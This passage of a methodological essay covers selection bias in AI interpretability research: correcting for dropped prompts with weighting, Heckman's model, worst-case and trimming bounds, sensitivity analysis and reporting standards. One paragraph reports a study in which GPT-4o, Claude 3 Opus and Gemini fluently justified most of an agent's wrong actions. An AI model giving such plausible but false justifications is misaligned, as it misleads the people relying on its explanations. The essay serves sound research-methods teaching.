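The earlier tool worked on 90 of 100 short prompts and 30 of 100 long ones, so each retained short prompt gets a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11 and each retained long prompt gets 1/0.3 = 3.33. With these weights, the 72 short and 12 long prompts with the mechanism count as 80 and 40 out of 200, which gives the same 60% as averaging the two groups' rates directly.

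Pan and Pan tried this on the GLM-5.3 data, using the number of operations in each problem as the recorded fact:

| Operations | Problems | Right answers | Weight | Compliant when right | Compliant when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 86 | 1.3 | 94% | 86% |
| 2 | 104 | 69 | 1.5 | 74% | 77% |
| 3 | 232 | 130 | 1.8 | 41% | 34% |
| 5 | 223 | 113 | 2.0 | 50% | 35% |
| 7 | 100 | 42 | 2.4 | 40% | 26% |
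| 8 | 123 | 44 | 2.8 | 50% | 37% |
| 11 | 103 | 31 | 3.3 | 61% | 53% |

These weights lower the estimate from 58.1% to 55.5%, which removes 34% of the gap. Fitting a smooth curve relating retention to the number of operations instead gives an estimate of 56.4%, which removes only 23%.

Most of the gap remains because the results aren't missing at random. Among problems with the same number of operations, the model was usually more compliant on the ones it answered correctly. A team that had dropped the incorrect answers wouldn't have the last column of the table, so it couldn't tell that the weighting had failed.

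Weighting by more features of each case, such as the size of the numbers, might remove more of the gap. But the method requires every kind of case to have some chance of getting through the filter, and it becomes unreliable when that chance is small. If a tool works on only 1% of prompts over 1,000 words, each success counts 100 times, so one odd result can greatly change the estimate.

This wasn't a problem for Pan and Pan, whose largest weight was 3.83. They calculated the effective sample size as

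$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = 472$$

so weighting cost them little precision compared with 515 unweighted cases. It can be a problem elsewhere. Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, found in simulations that standard machine-learning estimators can be very sensitive to their settings because they rely on these weights. Their alternative learns the weights directly, which avoids dividing by a small estimated probability.

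Weighting is reasonable when a tool fails for a mundane reason that the team has recorded, such as running out of memory on long prompts. It is a poor choice for correctness filters, because whatever caused a wrong answer probably also affected how the model worked on the problem, and the recorded facts are unlikely to capture all of that.

### Heckman's selection model

Economists have the same difficulty with wages, which they see only for people with jobs. SAS's *Selection Models* describes the classic example, in which a woman takes a job only if the wage exceeds what her time at home is worth to her. Women with jobs may therefore differ from other women of the same age and education in ways that also affect their wages. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) proposed a correction for this situation, where the results are missing not at random.

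The model has one equation for whether a case gets through the filter and another for its result. Suppose a tool measures how strongly a model relies on some mechanism, on a scale where most results fall between 0 and 1, but the tool fails on some prompts. The equations are

$$\text{retained if } w\gamma + u > 0$$

$$y = x\beta + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the result, and *x* and *w* are recorded facts about the prompt, with coefficients β and γ. The term *u* stands for everything unrecorded that helps the tool succeed, and ε for everything unrecorded that raises the result. The model assumes that *u* and ε are jointly normal, with standard deviations 1 and σ and correlation ρ.

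If ρ is zero, the results are missing at random. If ρ is positive, the tool tends to succeed on prompts where the mechanism is unusually strong, so the retained results are too high.

The size of the bias follows from the normal distribution. For a given value of *u*, the average of ε is ρσ*u*. The filter keeps only prompts where *u* is above −*w*γ, so the average *u* among retained prompts is above zero. For a normal variable with standard deviation 1, the average of the values above a cut-off of −*a* is

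$$\lambda(a) = \frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)}$$

where φ(*a*) is the height of the bell curve at *a* and Φ(*a*) is the area to its left, which here equals the chance of retention. Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. Putting these together,

$$E[y \mid \text{retained}] = x\beta + \rho\sigma\lambda(w\gamma)$$

The last term, ρσλ, is the selection bias. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, it would be:

| Retention rate | λ | Bias (ρσλ) |
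|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.195 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.798 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 1.271 | 0.13 |

A team that kept half of its prompts and found an average of 0.60 would therefore have a true average of about 0.52.

Heckman's title calls this a specification error because the bias is the same as if the analyst had left a variable, λ, out of a regression. The remedy is to put it back, in two steps:

1. Use all of the prompts to fit a probit model, which predicts the chance of retention from *w*, and calculate λ for each retained prompt.
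2. Use the retained prompts to regress *y* on *x* and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients describe all prompts instead of only the retained ones.

The first step uses the dropped prompts, so the team needs a record of them even though it has no results for them.

If the coefficient on λ is indistinguishable from zero, the data show no sign of selection bias, provided the model is right. SAS warns that the usual standard errors from the second step are wrong when there is selection bias, and that the method often estimates a correlation outside the possible range of −1 to 1.

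### Why the model needs an exclusion restriction

The effects of *x* and λ are hard to separate in the second step if *x* and *w* contain the same facts. λ is then a function of *x* alone, and Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, note that this function is close to a straight line over a wide range. Between retention rates of 16% and 84%, a straight line accounts for about 99% of the variation in λ.

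Suppose the tool fails more often on longer prompts, but the results it does return are higher for them. The mechanism could be stronger on long prompts, or the tool could be returning only the clearest long-prompt cases. A regression on length and λ can barely separate these explanations, because length and λ rise together.

The solution is an exclusion restriction, meaning that some variable in *w* affects whether a prompt is retained but not its result. Economists call such a variable an instrument. Suppose the true average is 0.50 and ρσ is 0.1, as before. Some setting unrelated to the prompts makes the tool work on 75% of one random half of them and 25% of the other half:

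| | Retention | λ | Average of retained results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 75% | 0.424 | 0.542 |
| Second half | 25% | 1.271 | 0.627 |

Both halves contain the same kinds of prompts, so the difference in averages, 0.085, must come from selection. Dividing it by the difference in λ, 0.847, gives ρσ = 0.10. The bias in the first half is then 0.10 × 0.424 = 0.042. Subtracting this from that half's average, 0.542, gives the true average, 0.50, without using any dropped results.

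This calculation still depends on the normal distribution to convert retention rates into values of λ, and interpretability results are often far from normal. Patching fractions can reach thousands of percent, and shares cluster at 0 and 1. Castell and Sillard (2021), in *The Treatment of Endogenous Selection Bias in Household Surveys by Heckman Model*, note that the two-step method doesn't require ε to be normal, whereas fitting both equations at once by maximum likelihood does. A version for yes-or-no results, such as whether the mechanism appears at all, requires fitting both equations at once.

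Some newer methods don't need an instrument. In *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable*, Kim and Lee (2025) use how retention varies with a continuous variable such as prompt length. Suppose a tool works on 60% of 50-word prompts, 80% of 200-word prompts and 60% of 800-word prompts. Under their assumptions, the selection bias depends only on the retention rate, so it is the same at 50 and 800 words. Comparing results at those two lengths cancels the bias and gives the actual change in the result between them.

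This method would be useful for studying how a mechanism varies between prompts. It is less useful for estimating how common or strong the mechanism is overall, because the method can't separate the overall level of the results from the selection bias.

### A proposal for randomising the search budget

No interpretability study seems to have fitted Heckman's model. Pan and Pan cite his paper but use only weighting. The number of operations in a problem wouldn't work as an instrument for their data, because it affects compliance as well as correctness.

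Survey researchers sometimes create an instrument on purpose. Castell and Sillard, of France's national statistics institute, describe giving a random subsample extra encouragement to respond, such as a payment or more follow-up calls. The encouragement changes who answers, but because the subsample is random, being in it is unrelated to a household's income.

The stronger protocol has to include the weaker one, so that everyone who would respond to the weaker protocol would also respond to the stronger one. A study meets this condition if it offers one group an online form and the other a choice of online or telephone. It doesn't if it offers the second group only the telephone, because some people who would fill in a form won't answer the phone.

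An interpretability team could try something similar with a tool that searches for an explanation and sometimes fails to find one, though nobody appears to have tested this. The team would randomly assign half of the prompts a limit of two attempts and the other half a limit of ten, and the tool would stop at its first success. Any prompt that succeeds within two attempts would therefore also succeed under a limit of ten, with the same result.

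The weak point is the exclusion restriction, because a longer search might find a different kind of explanation. If late successes tend to be sprawling explanations, and sprawl itself raises or lowers their scores, the budget affects the result directly and the correction fails. The team could check this by letting the tool continue after some early successes and comparing the later explanations with the first ones.

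Survey researchers can't test both protocols on the same household, but an interpretability team can allow ten attempts on every prompt and record which attempt succeeded. The team then knows which prompts it would have kept with a smaller budget of attempts, so the only reason to randomise the budget is to save computing.

The correction would still be a guess about prompts where the tool never succeeds. Castell and Sillard warn that if extra effort raises the response rate from 30% to 40%, the comparison shows how results change around that level of participation, but may not show much about people who would never respond.

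The team could check the model by using several budgets. In the example with a true average of 0.50, budgets that retained 25%, 50% and 75% of the prompts should give averages of 0.63, 0.58 and 0.54. If the averages followed a clearly different pattern, the team would have reason to distrust the model.

### A test of weighting against Heckman's model

In July 2026, Howe compared these corrections in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, using simulated data. About half of the results were missing, and the share kept fell from about 95% to 5% as the input increased. Howe trained neural networks to predict each result and give a 90% interval, which should contain the actual result 90% of the time.

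The important test is on inputs where at most 30% of the results were retained. With a correlation of ρ = 0.9 and an instrument available, the methods did as follows:

| Method | Intervals containing the result | Average error in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Weighting by the exact retention probabilities | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman, two steps | 88.9% | 0.002 |

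Weighting did worse than no correction, even though Howe supplied the exact probabilities, which a real team would have to estimate. Where retention is low, the few retained cases tend to have unusually high values of *u*, and therefore of ε. Weighting gives these unrepresentative cases more influence. When Howe set ρ to zero, so that the results were missing at random, the problem with the uncorrected intervals disappeared.

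Without the instrument, the intervals from Heckman's two-step method contained the result only 40.3% of the time. The data are also harder in this condition, since the uncorrected networks' coverage was just 28.8%. Heckman's method therefore still helped a little, but its average error was 0.778, larger than the standard deviation of the noise in the data (0.5).

Fitting both equations at once without an instrument gave intervals that contained the result much more often (84.7% of the time), but only because they were very wide. The predictions were still off by 0.582 on average.

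Howe's simulated data are a favourable test for Heckman's model, because Howe generated them with the normal errors and valid instrument that the model assumes. Howe also removed results from two real datasets, on house prices and wine quality, using a rule that included an instrument. When few results were kept, the two-step method had better-calibrated intervals than every other method except networks trained on the complete data. No method reached the 90% target on these two datasets.

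Howe then fitted Heckman's model, without an instrument, to published AI benchmark scores, which are incomplete because researchers choose which benchmarks to report. In 8 of the 13 fits, the correlation was exactly 1 or −1, a sign that the method had failed. A team that applied the model to an ordinary interpretability dataset without an instrument would probably get similar results.

### Worst-case bounds

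A team that doesn't want to make assumptions about the dropped cases can report a range instead of a single number. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits this approach to the economist Charles Manski, who proposed it in 1989. If *r* is the retention rate and *m* is the share of retained cases that show the mechanism, then

$$rm \;\le\; \text{share of all cases} \;\le\; rm + (1 - r)$$

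The lower bound is the rate if none of the dropped cases show the mechanism, and the upper bound is the rate if all of them do. For GLM-5.3, 299 of the 515 correct cases were compliant, so the rate across all 1,000 cases is between 29.9% and 78.4%.

The range is as wide as the share of missing cases, here 48.5 points. The same logic works for any result with fixed limits. For ratings from 1 to *M*, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives the width as (*M* − 1) times the missing share. If readers rate explanations from 1 to 5 and 10% of the ratings are missing, the range for the average is 0.4 points wide. Without further information or assumptions, no method can give a narrower range that is guaranteed to contain the true value.

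*AMEL* (2026), a study of whether earlier messages in a conversation bias a language model's yes-or-no judgements, checks its main result against worst-case assumptions about missing answers. Of 84,088 responses, 7.09% didn't contain a clear yes or no, often because the model wrote something like "This depends on". These failures were spread unevenly across the experimental conditions, so the study recalculated its results twice, filling in all the missing answers first in the way that would most exaggerate the effect and then in the way that would most reduce it.

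Worst-case bounds are most useful when few cases are missing. If 7% of the cases in each condition are missing, each condition's percentage is uncertain by 7 points and the difference between two conditions by 14. For Qwen3 30B, one model in the study, 28.4% of the responses were unclear, so the difference would be uncertain by about 57 points.

Mild assumptions can narrow these bounds without reducing them to a single estimate. For GLM-5.3, a team might assume that the model is at least as compliant when it is right as when it is wrong. The dropped cases then can't have a higher share than the retained ones, which lowers the upper bound from 78.4% to 58.1%. The team would need a reason for this assumption, which would be false for a mechanism that causes errors, such as copying the wrong number.

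### Lee's trimming bounds

A team comparing two conditions can often get a much narrower range. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method for this while studying Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. The government had randomly assigned applicants to the programme or a control group, but Lee could see wages only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had a job.

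Lee's method estimates the effect on the cases that the filter would keep under both conditions. It assumes monotonicity, meaning that switching from one condition to the other can add cases to the retained set or remove them, but not both.

Suppose a team randomly assigns 500 prompts to a new system prompt and 500 others to the old one, then measures how much the model relies on some component. The tool works on 400 prompts with the new system prompt and 300 with the old one. Under monotonicity, the extra 100 are prompts on which the tool works only because of the new system prompt. The share to trim from the larger group is

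$$p = \frac{0.80 - 0.60}{0.80} = 25\%$$

The team doesn't know which 100 prompts are the extra ones, so it considers the two extremes. Suppose the 400 scores consist of 100 each at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, for an average of 50%, and the average with the old system prompt is 45%:

| | Average, new system prompt | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 50% | +5 points |
| Remove the highest 100 scores | 40% | −5 points |
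| Remove the lowest 100 scores | 60% | +15 points |

The new system prompt could have lowered the model's reliance on the component by 5 points or raised it by 15, so this team can't tell which way the effect goes.

The width of Lee's bounds depends on the difference between the two groups' retention rates, not on how many cases are missing. In the Job Corps data 90 weeks after assignment, wages were missing for about 54% of people, yet the bounds on the programme's effect were 4.2% and 4.3%, so the employment rates in the two groups must have been almost identical. At 208 weeks, the worst-case bounds were −0.75 and 0.80 in log wages, too wide to be useful, while Lee's were −3.7% and 11.2%.

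Lee's bounds are wider when the retention rates differ more. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, had to trim 23.7% of the control group on one task and 29.3% on another. On the first task, the estimated effect was −4.96, with bounds of −7.01 and −3.34, so its direction was clear. On the second, the estimate was +0.77, with bounds of −1.58 and +1.90, so the effect could have been harmful or helpful. Kim and Lee complain that these bounds are often too wide to be informative.

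Most interpretability teams don't need this method, because they can run the same prompts under both conditions and compare those that pass the filter both times. They can also check monotonicity, which Lee could not. Monotonicity fails in the earlier fine-tuning example, where 40 prompts went from wrong to right and 10 went from right to wrong. The method is more useful in studies with people, for instance when each volunteer reads only one type of explanation and some quit before the end.

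### How different the dropped cases would have to be

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn a claim. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a version that any reader can apply to a published estimate and its confidence interval. It deals with hidden differences between treated and untreated groups, but an equally simple calculation works for dropped cases.

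Suppose a team claims that the share of cases showing a mechanism is above some threshold *t*. The claim holds if the share among the dropped cases is above

$$q = \frac{t - rm}{1 - r}$$

A team that looked only at GLM-5.3's correct answers might claim that the model is compliant on most problems, so *t* is 50%. Then *q* is (0.50 − 0.299)/0.485, or 41.4%. The claim fails if the dropped cases are at least 17 points less compliant than the retained ones. They were 15 points less compliant, so the claim is narrowly true.

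The study of famous buildings dropped many more cases, but its claim is more robust. It kept 300 of 1,000 prompts and found the same mechanism on 270 of them. The mechanism occurs on most of the 1,000 prompts if it also appears on at least 33% of the dropped ones, which is 57 percentage points below the 90% rate on the retained ones.

The team can judge whether a difference of 17 or 57 points is plausible by checking how much compliance varies with the facts it has recorded. Among the problems that GLM-5.3 got right, compliance ranged from 94% with one operation to 40% with seven. Since compliance varied by over 50 points with the number of operations, a 17-point difference between right and wrong answers would be unremarkable. A team with only the 515 correct cases should have concluded that its claim about most problems was fragile.

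Bjelac and colleagues make this kind of comparison more formal. They suppose that the analyst has already adjusted for the recorded facts, but that some hidden factor affects both retention and the result. The remaining bias then has a limit:

$$|\text{bias}| \le S \times C_Y \times C_S$$

The scale *S* comes from the data. *C*<sub>Y</sub> measures how strongly the hidden factor affects the result, and *C*<sub>S</sub> measures how much it would change the weights that correct for selection. If *S* is 0.7 and the other two are each 0.3, the bias is at most 0.063. If the factor affects only retention or only the result, the bias is zero.

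Nobody can measure a hidden factor, so Bjelac and colleagues suggest using recorded ones as a guide. For example, a team could pretend that it hadn't recorded prompt length, calculate how strong length would be as a hidden factor, and ask whether anything it failed to record is likely to be stronger. The researchers applied their method to the gender wage gap in the United States and concluded that only an implausibly strong hidden factor would overturn their result.

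When there is no instrument, Heckman's model also works better as a sensitivity analysis, in which the team tries a range of values for ρ instead of estimating it. With σ = 0.2, half of the prompts retained and a reported average of 0.60, the corrected average would range from 0.68 at ρ = −0.5 to 0.52 at ρ = 0.5. It would fall below 0.50 only if ρ were above about 0.63.

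## Reporting dropped cases

A reader can't work out a worst-case bound for a study, or judge any other correction, without knowing how many cases the researchers dropped. The necessary information takes only a few lines:

- the target population, and how the team drew its inputs from it
- each filter with its exact threshold, in the order the team applied them
- the number of inputs before and after each filter
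- whether the team chose each filter before or after seeing results
- the result on the dropped inputs, or the reason there isn't one

### A specimen table

In a hypothetical patching study, a team asks how often a model's middle layers supply the answer when the model names a novel's author. The team draws 1,000 novels at random from its target population, the novels in a library catalogue, and writes a prompt for each. It counts the mechanism as present if patching these layers raises the logit of the model's own answer by at least 1, so the result is defined even when that answer is wrong.

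| Filter | When the team chose it | Prompts before | Prompts after | Mechanism among dropped prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's surname is a single token | Before running the model | 1,000 | 800 | Not tested |
| Model names the right author | Before patching | 800 | 500 | 15 of a random 50 |
| Model gives its answer a probability of at least 20% | After the first patching results | 500 | 400 | 40 of 100 |

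The mechanism appears on 320 of the final 400 prompts, so the headline figure is 80%. The team added a confidence filter late, which removed 100 prompts. Including them lowers the figure to 360 of 500, or 72%. The random sample suggests that the mechanism also appears on about 90 of the 300 model errors. Including those errors lowers the figure to about 450 of 800, or 56%, give or take about 5 points. Nobody tested the 200 novels with longer surnames, so the share across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 45% to 65%, before allowing for sampling error.

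The order of the filters affects the counts. If this team had applied the confidence filter first, it would probably have counted many of the model errors under that filter instead. The last column also needs to give a reason wherever a number is missing, such as "not tested", "tool failed" or "undefined". Each reason calls for a different remedy, and a dash could mean any of them.

### The medical model

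Medicine has had a reporting standard for randomised trials, called CONSORT, since 1996. The latest version, in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), consists of a 30-item checklist and a flow diagram. The diagram shows how many people the researchers assessed for eligibility, assigned to each group, treated, followed up and included in the main analysis, with reasons for the losses. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the report should give the exact reason for excluding someone after randomisation, and "protocol deviation" is not enough.

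The CONSORT standard seems to make reports more complete. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials that found more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items in journals that endorsed CONSORT. They add that this doesn't prove cause and effect, since journals whose editors already cared about reporting may have been more likely to endorse it.

CONSORT also requires authors to define who is in each analysis. The usual recommendation is intention-to-treat, which analyses every randomised patient in their assigned group. Suppose researchers give a useless drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, and 60 in each group recover. The 20 sickest patients on the drug stop taking it because of side effects, and none of them recover. If the researchers drop those 20, the drug's recovery rate is 60 of 80, or 75%, against 60% for the placebo. Intention-to-treat gives 60% for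 both.

The same habit works for testing an interpretability tool, where the team counts every prompt it tried in the denominator. But for a claim about how the model works, a blank output is still missing data.

The analogy with clinical trials does not hold for early filters. When a trial excludes patients before randomisation, both groups still come from the same pool, so the comparison between them stays fair. The exclusions affect only how widely the result applies, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls the eligibility count arguably less important than the others. Many interpretability claims involve no randomised comparison. They are about how common a mechanism is, and an early correctness filter biases that figure directly. The number of cases considered before filtering may therefore be the most important count in a patching study.

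Dropped prompts are also much easier to recover than patients who leave a trial. Those patients may never come back, so researchers have to make assumptions about what happened to them. An interpretability team can usually rerun dropped prompts, so the specimen table has a column for their results, which the CONSORT diagram lacks. Rerunning prompts works less well for commercial models, which companies can change or withdraw without notice.

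Prompts take almost no effort to write, so a team could generate 10,000, throw most of them away and start its count with the rest. The count has to start with the first batch, including any pilot runs.

### An unrecorded selection rule

Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, show what happens without such a record. To test whether language models would justify bad decisions, they built an agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation, then had the models explain each of its actions in one sentence. Of 20 wrong actions per model, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified 16, and Gemini justified 19.

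The 20 cases came from 200 hourly steps, but the logs don't describe the selection in enough detail to rule out cherry-picking. The paper also doesn't give the total number of wrong actions. If there were 20, the GPT-4o result covers all of them and the rate is 80%. If there were 100, the rate could be from 16% to 96%. The published confidence interval, 58% to 92%, doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it treats the 20 cases as a random sample.

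Raval and colleagues also wrote down their formal definition of a wrong action only after running the experiment. They believe the cases fit the definition but can't show this for each one.

To its credit, the paper discloses all of these gaps, though it would have looked more convincing if it hadn't. The researchers could have prevented them with little effort by listing every wrong action in the 200 hours and using either all of them or a random 20.

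### Choosing filters in advance

Preregistration means writing down the filters, the scoring and the sample before seeing any results, and storing the document where other people can check its date. This stops a team from trying several filters and reporting only the one that gives the best results.

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) gives a good example of a recorded filter. The task was to copy a value from earlier in the prompt. After "A red, B blue, C green" and some other text, the model should follow a second "B" with "blue". The original plan required Qwen2.5-7B to pick the right value from the three candidates 95% of the time. It scored 92.97%, so Erramilli stopped before looking at any results from inside the model.

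The new plan kept only prompts on which the model picked the right value and gave it at least four times the average probability of the two wrong ones. Erramilli fixed this rule before the analysis and applied it to 3,072 fresh prompts, of which 2,612 (85%) passed. The study then took 1,536 of these in hash order. A hash is a scrambled code calculated from a piece of data, so sorting by it works like shuffling, but anyone can reproduce the order.

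Erramilli also reports that the desired value was the model's actual next word on only 24.45% of the unfiltered prompts. The retention rate is as high as 85% only because the filter compares the three candidate values and ignores every other word. The paper therefore limits its claim to prompts where the model already separates the right value from the other two. Reporting results for the 460 dropped prompts would improve the paper further.

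Erramilli stored the plan privately and says this is not an independent preregistration. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a language-model study outside interpretability, fixed its prompts, scoring and denominators in a public registry. Under its plan, any recorded deviation would reduce every claim to "descriptive only". There was a deviation, and the paper applied this rule.

Plans also need a rule for results that nobody can score. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never moves an unscoreable one into another category. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) allows changes to the plan only if the researchers archive them before the affected data exist.

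*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that researchers can't quietly weaken a claim after it misses a numerical threshold they set in advance. The same rule applies to the target population. If a team registers a claim about all prompts and finds the mechanism on 45% of them, it can't later present the work as a study of correct answers.

Preregistration doesn't remove the selection gap. If a team registers a plan to keep only correct answers, its result differs from the figure for all cases by exactly as much as it would have without the plan.

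### Random samples for manual work

Researchers who can analyse only a few prompts by hand can choose them at random beforehand and report on all of them. If a mechanism appears on all 20 prompts in a random sample, they can be 95% confident that it appears on at least 86% of the prompts they sampled from, whereas 20 hand-picked successes would show only that the mechanism exists.

An earlier study of the Mary-and-John task had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested this label on 150 examples from a large collection of ordinary text, and the head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still be fair for the original prompts, but it is a poor description of what the head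 does in general.

### What null models and resampling miss

Interpretability researchers have also proposed safeguards against other problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many areas at once.

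The paper recommends checking for similar false findings with null models, which are networks that can't contain the mechanism in question. For example, a team can give the same network random weights, repeat the whole analysis many times, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. In one test, researchers used probes to predict whether film reviews were positive, based on the activations of BERT, an early Google language model. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them at any layer from probes trained on 100 randomised versions of BERT, so the probes' success was weak evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment.

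Resampling tests whether a finding depends on the particular prompts in the dataset. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied it to circuits found with EAP-IG and related methods. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, so that some prompts appeared twice and others not at all, and found a circuit for each. They then measured the overlap between pairs of circuits:

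$$J = \frac{\text{connections in both circuits}}{\text{connections in either circuit}}$$

The average across three models and three tasks was 0.561. At that value, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and at that value the two circuits would share about 89.

Neither the null test nor resampling would reveal a filter that the team applied beforehand. Suppose a filter keeps 120 of the 200 prompts, and the mechanism appears on 90 of those 120 (75%) but on only 55% of the full set. If random networks show the mechanism on 5% of the retained prompts, the real network's 75% easily passes the null test. Resampling the 120 gives figures mostly between 67% and 83%, so the 75% looks solid, but no resample can include the 80 dropped prompts.

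A team that keeps only prompts with large effects can use random networks as a null model. Repeating the same selection on every random network shows how many apparent successes to expect from noise alone. This comparison doesn't measure how common the mechanism is among the dropped prompts.

A filter can also make it harder to choose between explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that when at least one explanation fits a test perfectly, removing questions can only enlarge the set of explanations that fit perfectly. Dropping prompts has the same effect. A circuit that always names the right person and a circuit that also reproduces the model's mistakes fit the model's correct answers equally well, so only the prompts it got wrong can distinguish them.

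### Objections

Analysing failures by hand can take a lot of time, but researchers can count them quickly and analyse only a random sample. Automated methods need no more computing for a dropped prompt than for a retained one. Some of the manual work is also becoming easier to automate. Haklay and colleagues built an AI agent that designs and runs its own experiments, and it needed an average of 14 tool calls to analyse each component of a circuit. Its explanations usually didn't match the published ones perfectly, so researchers would still need to check a sample.

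Strict rules could stop exploratory researchers from following up surprises, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework. These researchers should be free to change filters as often as they like. But when they publish, they should call the work exploratory, report roughly how many prompts they tried, and claim only that the mechanism exists. To make a claim about what the model usually does, they need fresh prompts and a fixed filter.

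Failures are also hard to interpret, because a model can go wrong in many ways and a broken tool may return nothing. A report therefore shouldn't have to explain every failure, but it should still count them all and can list some as unexplained. A team can often check whether a known mechanism is present on a failed prompt without knowing what else went wrong.

The cheapest useful report depends on the method. Every study should give its counts at each filter, and the additions below mostly use data that the team already has or can get by running the same code on more inputs:

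| Type of study | Cheap minimum |
|---|---|
| Probing | Test accuracy on every labelled input, even if the team filtered the training data |
| Patching | The raw change in logits on all prompts, including model errors |
| Circuits | Agreement with the model's own answer, separately for successes and errors |
| Steering | The share of all prompts that moved the wrong way |
| Attribution graphs | The number of prompts tried, and a small random sample beside the best examples |
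| Generated explanations | The number of blank or vague outputs, and the main score with and without the filters |
| Chain-of-thought tests | The number of runs that passed the filter for each model, and the result as a share of all runs |
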